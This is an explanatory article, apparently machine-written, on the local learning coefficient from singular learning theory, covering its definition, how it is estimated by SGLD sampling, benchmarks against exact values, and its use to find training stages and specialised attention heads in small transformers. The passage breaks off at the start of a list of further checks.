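# The Local Learning Coefficient: Estimating the Complexity of Trained Neural Networks

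## What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a trained neural network is. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry. A neural network computes its answers using a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss L(w), which measures how badly the network with parameters w predicts the data. In this theory, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Training stops at parameters w*, which are surrounded by a region of other parameters that do nearly as well. The LLC measures how fast that region shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. A low LLC means the region shrinks slowly, so the parameters don't need to be set as precisely.

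### Why counting parameters fails

A natural measure of a model's complexity is d, its number of parameters, and classical statistics gives good reasons to use it. The Bayesian information criterion, which Schwarz introduced in 1978, scores a model by n L_n + (d/2) log n, where n is the number of data points and L_n is the model's average loss on them. Lower scores are better, so adding a parameter improves the score only if it reduces n L_n by more than ½ log n.

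The derivation only works for regular models. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and if its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small parameter changes in each direction, and it is positive definite when a small change in any direction changes the predictions. If the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, this matrix at the best parameters equals the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The loss of a regular model is therefore bowl-shaped near its optimum, rising in every direction from a single lowest point.

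Neural networks are singular, as a ReLU unit shows. The unit passes on a positive input unchanged and otherwise outputs zero, so the network computes the same function if the weights going into the unit are doubled and the weights coming out are halved. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming ones can take any value without affecting the function. Parameters that have no effect still count towards d. Their number also varies across parameter space, so a single corrected count for the whole architecture would not work.

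Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines*, proved that the correct coefficient of log n is a positive rational number λ that is at most half the number of parameters. Even in a tiny network, λ can be far below this bound. Watanabe's example is the four-parameter network a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx), trained on data whose true function is zero everywhere. The classical criterion gives this network a complexity penalty of 2 log n, but the correct penalty is (2/3) log n.

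### The definition by volume

Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, turned λ into a property of one particular set of parameters. Draw a small ball around w* in which no parameter has a lower loss than w* itself. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

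The exponent λ, also written λ(w*), is the LLC. The constant c is not used again. The multiplicity m is a positive integer that determines a slowly varying logarithmic correction, which disappears when m = 1.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its loss above the minimum is w₁² + w₂². The parameters with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1, and dividing ε by 16 divides the volume by 16. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂⁴, the volume within the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1 is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4, and dividing ε by 16 only roughly halves the volume.

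The second example also shows where m comes from. When the loss is a product of even powers, each parameter raised to the power 2k gives a candidate exponent 1/(2k). The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of parameters that attain it. For w₁²w₂⁴ the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. For w₁²w₂² both are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and the volume in the same square is close to 2√ε (−log ε).

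Most losses are not products, but Hironaka proved in 1964 that a change of coordinates can turn any analytic loss into a product near its minimum. The new coordinates distort volume, so each candidate becomes (h+1)/(2k), where h measures the distortion. Finding these coordinates by hand is hard. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers only models with two parameters, and for large networks researchers have to estimate the LLC by sampling.

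In a regular model every parameter contributes 1/2, so λ = d/2 and m = 1, which recovers the classical penalty. λ can also be read in bits. Halving the tolerated error ε multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), and specifying a region that fills a fraction 2^(−λ) of a larger one takes λ bits. Each halving therefore takes about λ bits, which is one bit for the bowl and a quarter of a bit for w₁²w₂⁴.

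When the best parameters form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it, 2λ is the number of parameters minus the number of flat directions, which are those that leave the loss unchanged. Lau and colleagues give an example where this fails, the loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which is zero along the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. On the line, one direction is flat and λ = 1/2. At the origin, no direction is flat, so counting flat directions would rank it as more tightly constrained than the line. But λ is only 1/4 there, because the loss rises as the eighth power of the distance. The Hessian is also misleading at the origin, where all its entries are zero, which would suggest that no direction affects the loss.

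The LLC also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Such a change scales small volumes by factors between two fixed positive bounds, which can change c but not the LLC. The volume V(ε) at a given ε can change, and so can measures of flatness that use the Hessian. For example, the doubling and halving of ReLU weights described above can change how sharp a minimum looks without changing the network's behaviour.

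### Fit against complexity

The reason to care about this exponent is a theorem about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of parameters. It spreads weight over all of them in proportion to exp(−n L_n(w)), times a prior that expresses what it assumed before seeing data. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of the total weight there, so the learner favours regions where it is low. Near w* it is

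F_n ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n,

with a further term −(m−1) log log n and a remainder that stays bounded. The first term is the price of bad fit and the second the price of complexity. Two regions with equal loss differ only in the second, so the odds in favour of the one with the lower LLC grow as n raised to the difference. In the example of the line and the isolated point, the point wins, by a factor that grows as n^(1/4).

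When the losses differ, the region a Bayesian learner prefers depends on the amount of data. Suppose region A's loss per data point is 0.001 lower than region B's, but its LLC is 10 higher. Over n data points, A's total loss is lower by 0.001n, but its complexity penalty is higher by 10 log n. The learner prefers the simpler region B up to roughly 117,000 data points, and A beyond that. More data can therefore move the learner from a simple solution to a complicated one, even though the solutions themselves haven't changed.

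The formula depends on several conditions. It needs w* to be at least as degenerate (to have at least as much of this slack) as any equally good parameter nearby. It also needs a technical condition, relative finite variance, which holds automatically when the model can represent the truth exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether real data satisfy this condition. The theorem describes Bayesian learners in the limit of infinite data, whereas networks train by gradient descent on finite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the error at finite n may be enormous in systems with as many dimensions as neural networks. These limitations don't affect the definition of the LLC, which describes the shape of the loss, but they do limit how confidently one can predict from the LLC where training will end up.

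### From Watanabe to Timaeus

Watanabe's coefficient is global. It is the lowest local value among all of a model's best parameters, so it depends on both the model and the true distribution. Lau and colleagues credit it to Watanabe (2001), *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, though the 1999 conference paper already contains the theorem. The local version reached a wider audience through an August 2023 preprint by Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei of the University of Melbourne. Zach Furman and George Wang joined them for a 2024 revision, which was retitled *The Local Learning Coefficient* and appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025. The largest network in the preprint had 1.9 million parameters, and its estimates were near 1,000, compared with 950,000 for a regular model of the same size. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025)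 extends the estimates to deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, image models and transformer language models.

By then the theory had attracted interest among AI safety researchers. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a two-week meeting for that June. Later that year, Timaeus started as a research group applying the theory to alignment, and Murfet left a tenured position in mathematics to direct Timaeus's research. In 2026 the Timaeus team and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team set up a larger nonprofit, which launched as Sequent and is now called Resolution.

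### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Some introductions to singular learning theory for AI safety readers linked degenerate parameters to simpler functions, and simpler functions to good performance on new data. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argued that the theorems do not establish the first link. Large networks can fit random labels, so something must bias them towards functions that generalise. Free energy biases a Bayesian learner towards parameters with a low LLC, but whether those parameters encode simple functions depends on how the model turns parameters into functions.

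Skalse's example, in its corrected form, is a polynomial with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1). Intuitively, the constant seems the better choice. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because the parameters can move in more directions without changing the function, and that this learner would therefore tend to choose x⁴ even though it is more complicated.

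The exact values do not quite support this. When one of these polynomials is the true function and the inputs are varied enough to tell polynomials apart, the loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient. The five errors involve separate parameters, so their exponents add. Each contributes 1/2, however many parameters it multiplies together, so λ is 5/2 for both x⁴ and the constant. (If the only data point is (1, 1), every solution has λ = 1/2.) Counting flat directions at the most degenerate parameters gives 14 for x⁴ and 13 for the constant, which is presumably why x⁴ looks more degenerate. It is more degenerate only in its multiplicity, which is 11 compared with 7 for the constant and affects only the log log n term.

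The objection still holds, since a cleaner example is easy to build. In an appendix written partly in response to Skalse, Lau and colleagues consider a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is something simple like the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so a Bayesian learner with this model is biased towards the lookup table. Skalse is therefore right on the general point that a low LLC does not, on its own, show that a network has learned a simple function.

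Murfet replied to Skalse in the comments that no one had claimed that the LLC measures this. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a function, is a property of the function alone. The LLC measures how hard it is to home in on a function within a given model, so its value for the same function can differ between architectures. Murfet then separated two questions about generalisation. The first is how models with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, which Murfet thought the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. Murfet conceded that the theory does not yet explain this, and that some readers had come to believe it did. The theory does reduce the question to why L₀, λ and ν are all low for real networks, since the expected error on new data is roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/n. Here L₀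 is the loss at the optimum and ν is a second coefficient, the singular fluctuation. Skalse accepted that this reduction is non-trivial, but thought that studying the map from parameters to functions directly would lead to more progress.

On this reply, the LLC measures complexity relative to a model, not the complexity of the learned function independent of the model. It is therefore reasonable to compare the LLCs of two checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of one network on the same data, but not to compare LLCs across architectures to see which learned the simpler function.

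There is still some reason to expect the two kinds of complexity to go together in neural networks. Another reply in the thread gives the example of a ReLU network that fits a curve with straight segments. When two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the function, so a simpler curve brings extra degeneracy. Skalse called the polynomial example pathological and thought a low λ "almost certainly is correlated with simplicity" in neural networks. Both sides agreed on this conjecture, but no theorem backs it. They also agreed that, for the time being, the theory looked most useful for studying abrupt changes during training.

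## How the estimator works and where it can be checked

Nobody can measure the volume V(ε) directly for a large network. If the LLC is 1,000, halving ε shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^1000, so random points around w* would almost never land in the low-loss region. Instead, Lau and colleagues start from the free energy formula and turn it into an average that a sampler can estimate.

### From free energy to an average loss

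Solving the free energy formula for the LLC gives

λ(w*) ≈ (F_n − n L_n(w*)) / log n.

Computing L_n(w*) takes one pass over the data. F_n is much harder to compute because it is the negative logarithm of an integral over all parameter values in a small ball around w*.

The first change is to drop the ball. A sampler explores parameter space in random steps, and it is awkward to stop it at a sharp boundary in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues use a Gaussian pull towards w* instead, with a strength γ. Together with the loss, it gives the tempered posterior

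p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

This distribution favours parameters with a low loss that lie close to w*. The inverse temperature β sets how heavily the loss is weighted. At β = 1 the distribution is the ordinary Bayesian posterior with the pull towards w* as its prior, and at β = 0 only the pull remains.

The second change replaces the integral with an average, using the result behind Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). Let F(β) be the free energy when the loss has weight β. If the pull has a total weight of one, then F(0) = 0 and F(1) = F_n. The slope of F at any β is the average of n L_n(w) over the tempered posterior. By the mean value theorem, the slope equals F(1) − F(0) at some β between 0 and 1, and at that β the average total loss is exactly the free energy. Watanabe proved that this β is close to 1/log n for large n, whatever the model.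 Putting the average in place of F_n gives the estimator

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The sampler perturbs the parameters, and the estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by nβ. With a million data points, nβ is about 72,382, so an average rise of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72.

The volume law leads to the same formula. If the volume with excess loss below s grows as s^λ, the excess loss under the tempered posterior has a density proportional to s^(λ−1) exp(−nβs). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. The argument holds for any β if nβ is large, but it ignores the difference between the loss on n data points and the loss on unlimited data. At β = 1, this difference causes an error that does not shrink as n grows. At β = 1/log n, the sampler reaches higher losses, where the signal is log n times larger but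 the noise is only about √(log n) times larger. The relative error then falls only as 1/√(log n), so going from a million data points to a trillion cuts it by less than a third.

This derivation has a gap because Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded region of parameter space, and the Gaussian pull doesn't confine the parameters to one. Lau and colleagues show that the average recovers the coefficient of log n for the distribution with the pull, but they only conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC for suitable γ. In practice, w* also comes from training on the same data the estimator uses, though they saw no harm from this in their tests.

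Watanabe's own estimator compares the average loss at two values of β that the user must choose. In *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, Takio and Suzuki (2025) avoid this choice by keeping β = 1/log n and subtracting the loss of the posterior-averaged prediction. This lowered the variance in their tests on small textbook models.

### Sampling with small batches

Traditional samplers compute a gradient over the whole dataset at every step, which is too expensive for large networks. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise. The procedure is:

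1. Compute L_n(w*) and set β = 1/log n. Choose γ, a step size η, a batch size and a number of steps. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a minibatch. Compute its loss at the current w and the gradient g of that loss. Store the loss.
3. Replace w with w − (η/2)[nβ g + γ(w − w*)] + √η ξ, where ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Discard the losses from the burn-in, the early part of the run in which the loss is still climbing away from L_n(w*).
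5. Average the remaining losses, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.
6. If there is compute to spare, run several independent chains from w* and average their estimates.

The sampler already computes the minibatch loss to get the gradient, so reusing that loss to estimate L_n(w) takes no extra compute. A chain takes about as much compute as the same number of ordinary training steps. Updating only one component's weights in step 3 gives the LLC of that component.

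Lau and colleagues found the step size to be the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not have time to spread out and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the chain diverge. They recommend checking the step size with the acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older sampler that uses this probability to reject inaccurate steps. SGLD rejects nothing, but the average probability still shows how accurate its steps are. Lau and colleagues aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. They also recommend running the chain until the loss has fully levelled off, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

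The estimate can also be negative if the chain moves into a region where the loss is lower than at w*. A larger γ makes this less likely. But if γ is too large, the pull toward w* outweighs the loss, and the samples provide little information about the shape of the loss around w*. Lau and colleagues suggest values between 1 and 10.

### A quadratic example

For a quadratic loss one can work out the average exactly and see what these settings do. Suppose the loss exceeds its minimum by ½ Σ μu², where each direction has a displacement u and a curvature μ. Write a for nβ. The tempered posterior is then Gaussian, with variance 1/(aμ + γ) in each direction, and the estimator gives

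λ̂ = ½ Σ aμ/(aμ + γ).

Take three directions with curvatures 1, 0.001 and 0, and a million data points, so that a is about 72,382. Two of the directions are curved, so the true LLC is 1. The contributions to the estimate are:

| γ | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.001 | Curvature 0 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.44 |

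The true LLC counts every curved direction equally, however slight the curvature, but the estimate counts a direction fully only if its curvature is well above γ/a, which is about 0.000014 in the first row and 0.14 in the last. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) call this kind of count a soft rank in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. Less data has a similar effect to a stronger pull. With γ = 1 and only 1,000 data points, the estimate is 0.56.

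Directions where the loss is not quadratic behave the same way. If the loss rises as u⁴, the direction should contribute 1/4. With a million data points, it contributes almost exactly that at γ = 1, but only about 0.002 at γ = 10,000.

At finite settings, the estimator measures the LLC at a certain resolution, which acts as a threshold between curved and flat directions. Any threshold gives the right count if it falls in a clear gap between the two. But the count depends on the threshold when the curvatures decrease continuously towards zero, as Ji and colleagues found in a language model with a billion parameters.

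The same example shows why the step size is hard to choose. Suppose γ = 1 and the sampler uses exact gradients. The chain diverges along the steepest direction if η is above about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. At η = 10⁻⁵ the chain is stable, but its steps are large enough to exaggerate the spread in that direction, and the estimate settles at 1.10 instead of 0.99. A longer run does not remove this excess, because it comes from the step size. Reducing η to 10⁻⁶ shrinks the excess to 0.01, but the loss in the shallow direction then takes about 41,000 steps to come within 5% of its final level, compared with about 4,100 at η = 10⁻⁵. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the size of the bias from the step size as an open problem for a general loss.

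### Tests on deep linear networks

To check the estimates, researchers need models whose LLC they can calculate. The 2023 preprint had recovered true values only in toy models with two parameters. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinearity in between. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their parameters are highly degenerate. For example, multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the function unchanged. Miki Aoyagi had recently derived a formula for the exact learning coefficient of these networks.

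Furman and Lau generated random networks in six size groups, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, with 54 to 100 networks in each group. They gave about half of the weight matrices a random, usually lower, rank to make the networks more realistic, and used each network to label its own synthetic data, so its parameters were optimal by construction. With γ = 1 and only the last 10% of each chain used, the estimates closely followed the theoretical values across the whole range, even when ordinary training had to find the parameters first. These tests became the main evidence for accuracy in the 2025 paper by Lau and colleagues. The tests needed tuning for each size group, with the step size falling from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest, and some chains still diverged.

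Furman and Lau also ran two checks on small ReLU networks. In a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, SGLD and MALA gave almost identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. MALA uses full gradients, so the minibatches in SGLD were not distorting the result. There was no exact value to compare with, so the agreement does not show that either estimate was correct. In the second check, they rescaled neighbouring layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, which does not change the function or the true LLC. The estimate stayed the same, but only because they had adjusted each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling.

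### A benchmark with exact values

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) found a weakness in the comparison with Aoyagi's formula. The formula gives the lowest LLC among all of a network's best parameters, but a randomly generated set of parameters may have a higher one. The theoretical values were therefore only lower bounds on the true LLCs.

For example, suppose a network has two layers, each a 2×2 matrix, whose product should be zero. If the first matrix is zero and the second is invertible, changing the first matrix in any of its four independent directions raises the loss, so λ = 4/2 = 2. If both matrices have rank one and their product is zero, only three independent directions raise the loss, so λ = 3/2. Aoyagi's formula gives 3/2 in both cases because the two networks compute the same function.

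Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark of points in parameter space whose exact LLC is known. The "special" points are the most degenerate. They have the lowest LLC, which Aoyagi's formula gives exactly, and Hitchcock and Hoogland generated them in networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The "generic" points are usually less degenerate. Their exact LLCs come from a 2024 result by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi, which relates the LLC to the ranks of products of neighbouring layers. Applying this result requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited these networks to about 10,000 parameters. For both kinds of points, a random change of basis in each layer makes the weights look less artificial without changing the LLC.

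They compared five samplers:

- plain SGLD
- SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which divides each parameter's step size by a running average of the size of its recent gradients
- an Adam-like version, which also averages the gradients themselves over recent steps
- stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which gives the chain momentum and friction
- the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT), which also adjusts the friction during the run

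Each chain took 50,000 steps on a dataset of a million points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland discarded the first 90%.

At the special parameters, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. But with plain SGLD, many chains diverged at the step sizes where the rest were accurate. The RMSProp and Adam-like versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less between networks, and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly by LLC. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters, and smaller at 100 million than at 10 million. The quadratic example suggests why adapting the step size helps, since a single η has to be small enough for the steepest direction and large enough for the shallowest.

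Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to the Adam-like version because its failures are easier to notice. When the step size is too large, RMSProp's estimates jump far above d/2, the highest value theory allows, whereas the Adam-like version's estimates get worse gradually. They saw similar advantages over plain SGLD for an attention head in a small transformer, where they could compare stability but not accuracy.

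The errors also depended on how degenerate the parameters were. Hitchcock and Hoogland could test both generic parameters and special, more degenerate ones only in small networks. There, plain SGLD was accurate at generic parameters but gave values that were too low at special ones. The RMSProp and Adam-like versions gave values that were too high at generic parameters and at most slightly too high at special ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in these small networks, but nobody knows whether that holds at generic parameters in larger ones.

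These biases both tend to exaggerate the difference between the estimates at two points. Plain SGLD lowers the estimate at the more degenerate point, and RMSProp raises it at the less degenerate one. The order of the two estimates is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap.

Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC always equals half the codimension of the set of best parameters, where the codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of that set. In other models, half the codimension is only an upper bound on the LLC. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴ from the previous section, half the codimension is 1/2, while the LLC at the origin is 1/4. The benchmark still tests the samplers in a meaningful way, because the loss is not quadratic at the special parameters, but it cannot show whether they would find an LLC below half the codimension.

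### Why there is no convergence proof

Standard proofs that SGLD samples from the right distribution assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss grows far from the minimum, and many assume it grows no faster than linearly. Deep linear networks break this condition. With N layers, the output contains products of N weights, so the squared error is a polynomial of degree 2N and its gradient has degree 2N − 1. Only a one-layer network meets the condition, and it has no degeneracy.

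Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden showing that the full-gradient version of SGLD diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly, so the problem is not just that the proofs are too cautious. This can happen, for example, when the loss in one direction is u⁴. With a million data points, γ = 1 and η = 10⁻⁶, a chain that gets further than about 3.7 from the minimum overshoots so much that each step tends to take it further away. Noise will carry the chain that far if it runs for long enough.

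In this example, though, the chain usually stays within a few hundredths of the minimum, and a run of 50,000 steps would almost never reach the dangerous region. The chains in deep linear networks may avoid such regions for a similar reason, but nobody has proved it. A proof for a bounded parameter space would not be enough, because the Gaussian pull sets no boundary and the experiments worked without one. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the central open problem to be what determines the region a chain actually explores, which they call its "effective support".

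## What the estimates show about training stages and model components

The order of two LLC estimates is more reliable than their exact values, so the most informative results come from comparisons within one architecture. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They varied the learning rate (the size of each training step), the batch size (images per step) and the momentum (how much of the earlier steps carries over into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were each associated with lower LLC estimates and higher accuracy on new images. Training loss fell to almost zero in most runs, so it could not have distinguished most of these networks. The result fits the formula in which a lower λ means a lower expected error on new data. But the settings changed both the LLC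 and the accuracy, so the experiment does not show that one caused the other.

### Steps in a toy model

The LLC also changes while a single network trains, and in a small enough network researchers can calculate exact values to compare with the estimates. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in the solutions that matter most, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

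The network has 18 parameters, with two coordinates and one added constant for each of its six inputs. If the six arrows form a hexagon, rotating it is the only small change that leaves the loss the same, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. If five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input, that input's three parameters can also change slightly without affecting the loss, so λ = 14/2 = 7. The pentagon is simpler but has a higher loss, 0.069 compared with 0.048.

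A Bayesian learner should therefore prefer the pentagon when data is scarce and the hexagon when there is more. Chen and colleagues used the exact values to predict the main transition of this kind, and sampling confirmed it. Ordinary training followed a similar path. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. Chen and colleagues proposed that a matching change in what a Bayesian learner would prefer underlies each sudden change in training. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. They based it on the pattern they had seen, so that pattern cannot also count as a test of it.

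### Five stages in a language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in the training of a small language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model was a transformer, a network whose attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. It had about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each, without the non-attention layers that transformers normally have. They trained it for 50,000 steps on text from the Pile, a large public collection.

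They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, although these are not minima of the loss, and smoothed the resulting curve. They placed a stage boundary at each plateau, where the slope of the curve against the logarithm of training time is zero or nearly zero. A program can place the boundaries without human judgement, but they depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how small a slope counts as a plateau. The procedure found five stages, which are hard to see in the loss.

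Two of the stages involve induction heads, which continue patterns that have already appeared in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" when "Mrs" appears again. This takes two layers. A previous-token head in the first layer records, at each token, which token came before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses this information to find what followed "Mrs" last time.

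| Stage | Steps | What the model learned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) | Predictions came close to the frequencies of pairs in the data |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common longer sequences, some with gaps | Loss fell on common three- and four-token sequences relative to other text, and removing information about token position began to do harm |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | Two first-layer heads paid more attention to the preceding token |
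| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | Two second-layer heads began looking back to earlier occurrences of the current token, and predictions improved more for tokens late in a text |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | – |

Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries from the LLC curve alone, so they did not choose them to fit the behaviour. But they then searched for behaviours that changed in each stage, without having predicted which ones would. Such a search is likely to find something in a model that is learning quickly. The induction heads are the strongest case, because earlier research had already described them and how to measure them. Even there the match is approximate, because the heads that later form the induction circuit began to work together during LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions.

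The LLC fell during LM3, so by this measure the model became simpler while it was still learning. The usual accounts of stagewise learning describe only increases in complexity. The free energy formula allows a fall, but no theory explains when one should happen. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages in all five of their training runs, but when some of the same researchers later trained three more copies of the model, the LLC did not fall in every run.

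A second experiment, by Hoogland and colleagues, shows more clearly what a fall in the LLC can mean. They trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on lists of points, each generated by a different linear rule plus noise. The model had to infer the rule from the earlier points and predict the next value. It first learned to predict values close to zero, the best guess without using the examples, and then learned to use them. In the next two stages, the LLC dropped sharply while the model kept improving on typical lists but got worse on lists with unusually large inputs. Over the same period, many weights went to zero in the final normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers used to compute the output, so the output no longer depended on many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this accounts for part of the drop.

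In this experiment, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the curvatures) and its largest curvatures showed only one of the four boundaries found using the LLC.

### The LLC of one component

An estimate for the whole model can show that something changed, but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines two narrower versions of the coefficient.

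The weight-refined LLC is the LLC of the loss as a function of one component's weights, v, with all other parameters, u, fixed at their trained value u*. This LLC is taken at the trained v, and to estimate it the sampler updates only v in the loss L(u*, v).

The data-refined LLC uses the same definition but measures the loss on a chosen dataset, such as computer code, instead of the training data. The sampler uses this dataset both to take its steps and to compute the average loss. One can combine the two versions to measure, for example, a single attention head on code.

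The LLCs of separate components do not add up to the LLC of the model. Suppose the loss is (w₁ + w₂)². Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the model's LLC is 1/2. If w₂ is fixed at zero, the loss is w₁², and the LLC for w₁ is also 1/2. The same is true for w₂ when w₁ is fixed at zero. The two component values total 1 because a fixed weight cannot offset changes in the other.

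### How the heads differ

Wang and colleagues measured the weight-refined LLC of all 16 heads in the language model from the stage study. For comparison, they also sorted the heads by function without using the LLC. They looked at where each head attends and used ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring how much the loss rises. They ablated each head by replacing its output with the output's average over the data, then examined the 1,000 tokens that the model predicted worst as a result.

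This gave two previous-token heads, two induction heads, one head that attends mainly to the current token, and eleven multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps, such as "prevent … from" or a matching pair of brackets.

Wang and colleagues then gave the LLC curves to a standard clustering algorithm, which groups curves that are close together throughout training. The groups matched the heads' functions, though less cleanly in the first layer, where some settings put one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. In the second layer, every algorithm they tried separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye, and with only eight heads in a layer, the usual statistics for judging clusters helped little. The better evidence is that groups fitted to this model also classified most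 of the heads correctly in the three new training runs.

Among the second-layer heads, those with a higher LLC at the end of training had generally memorised more multigrams. The heads with the lowest LLCs follow a simple rule, such as matching brackets or repeating an earlier pattern. This is some evidence for Skalse and Murfet's shared conjecture that a low LLC tends to accompany a simple function in neural networks. The comparison is fair because the heads are all the same size and belong to the same model, but there are only eight of them.

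Wang and colleagues predicted that induction heads would have a higher LLC on code than on the training data, because code repeats names and syntax. They also predicted that heads specialised in multigrams that are rare in code would have a lower one. Both predictions held. Unexpectedly, the two induction heads ended training with nearly the same LLC on ordinary data, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head had specialised in the kinds of repetition found in code, and ablation confirmed that the two heads differed. Disabling the head with the higher LLC on code did the most harm to repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, while the harm from disabling the other was not concentrated on those patterns.

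### The multigram circuit

A single head can learn a simple multigram, but more complicated ones may need heads in both layers to work together. Wang and colleagues expected this coordination to start around LM3, when the model begins to behave differently from a one-layer transformer. To track what each head had learned about simple multigrams, they used the predictions of a trained one-layer transformer as the data for the data-refined LLC.

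From LM3 onwards, this LLC fell in the first-layer multigram heads and rose for a time in the second layer. The fall surprised Wang and colleagues because ablation showed that the first-layer heads were still mainly predicting multigrams. They suggested that these heads stopped predicting some simple multigrams and started passing information to the second layer.

Three further checks supported this:

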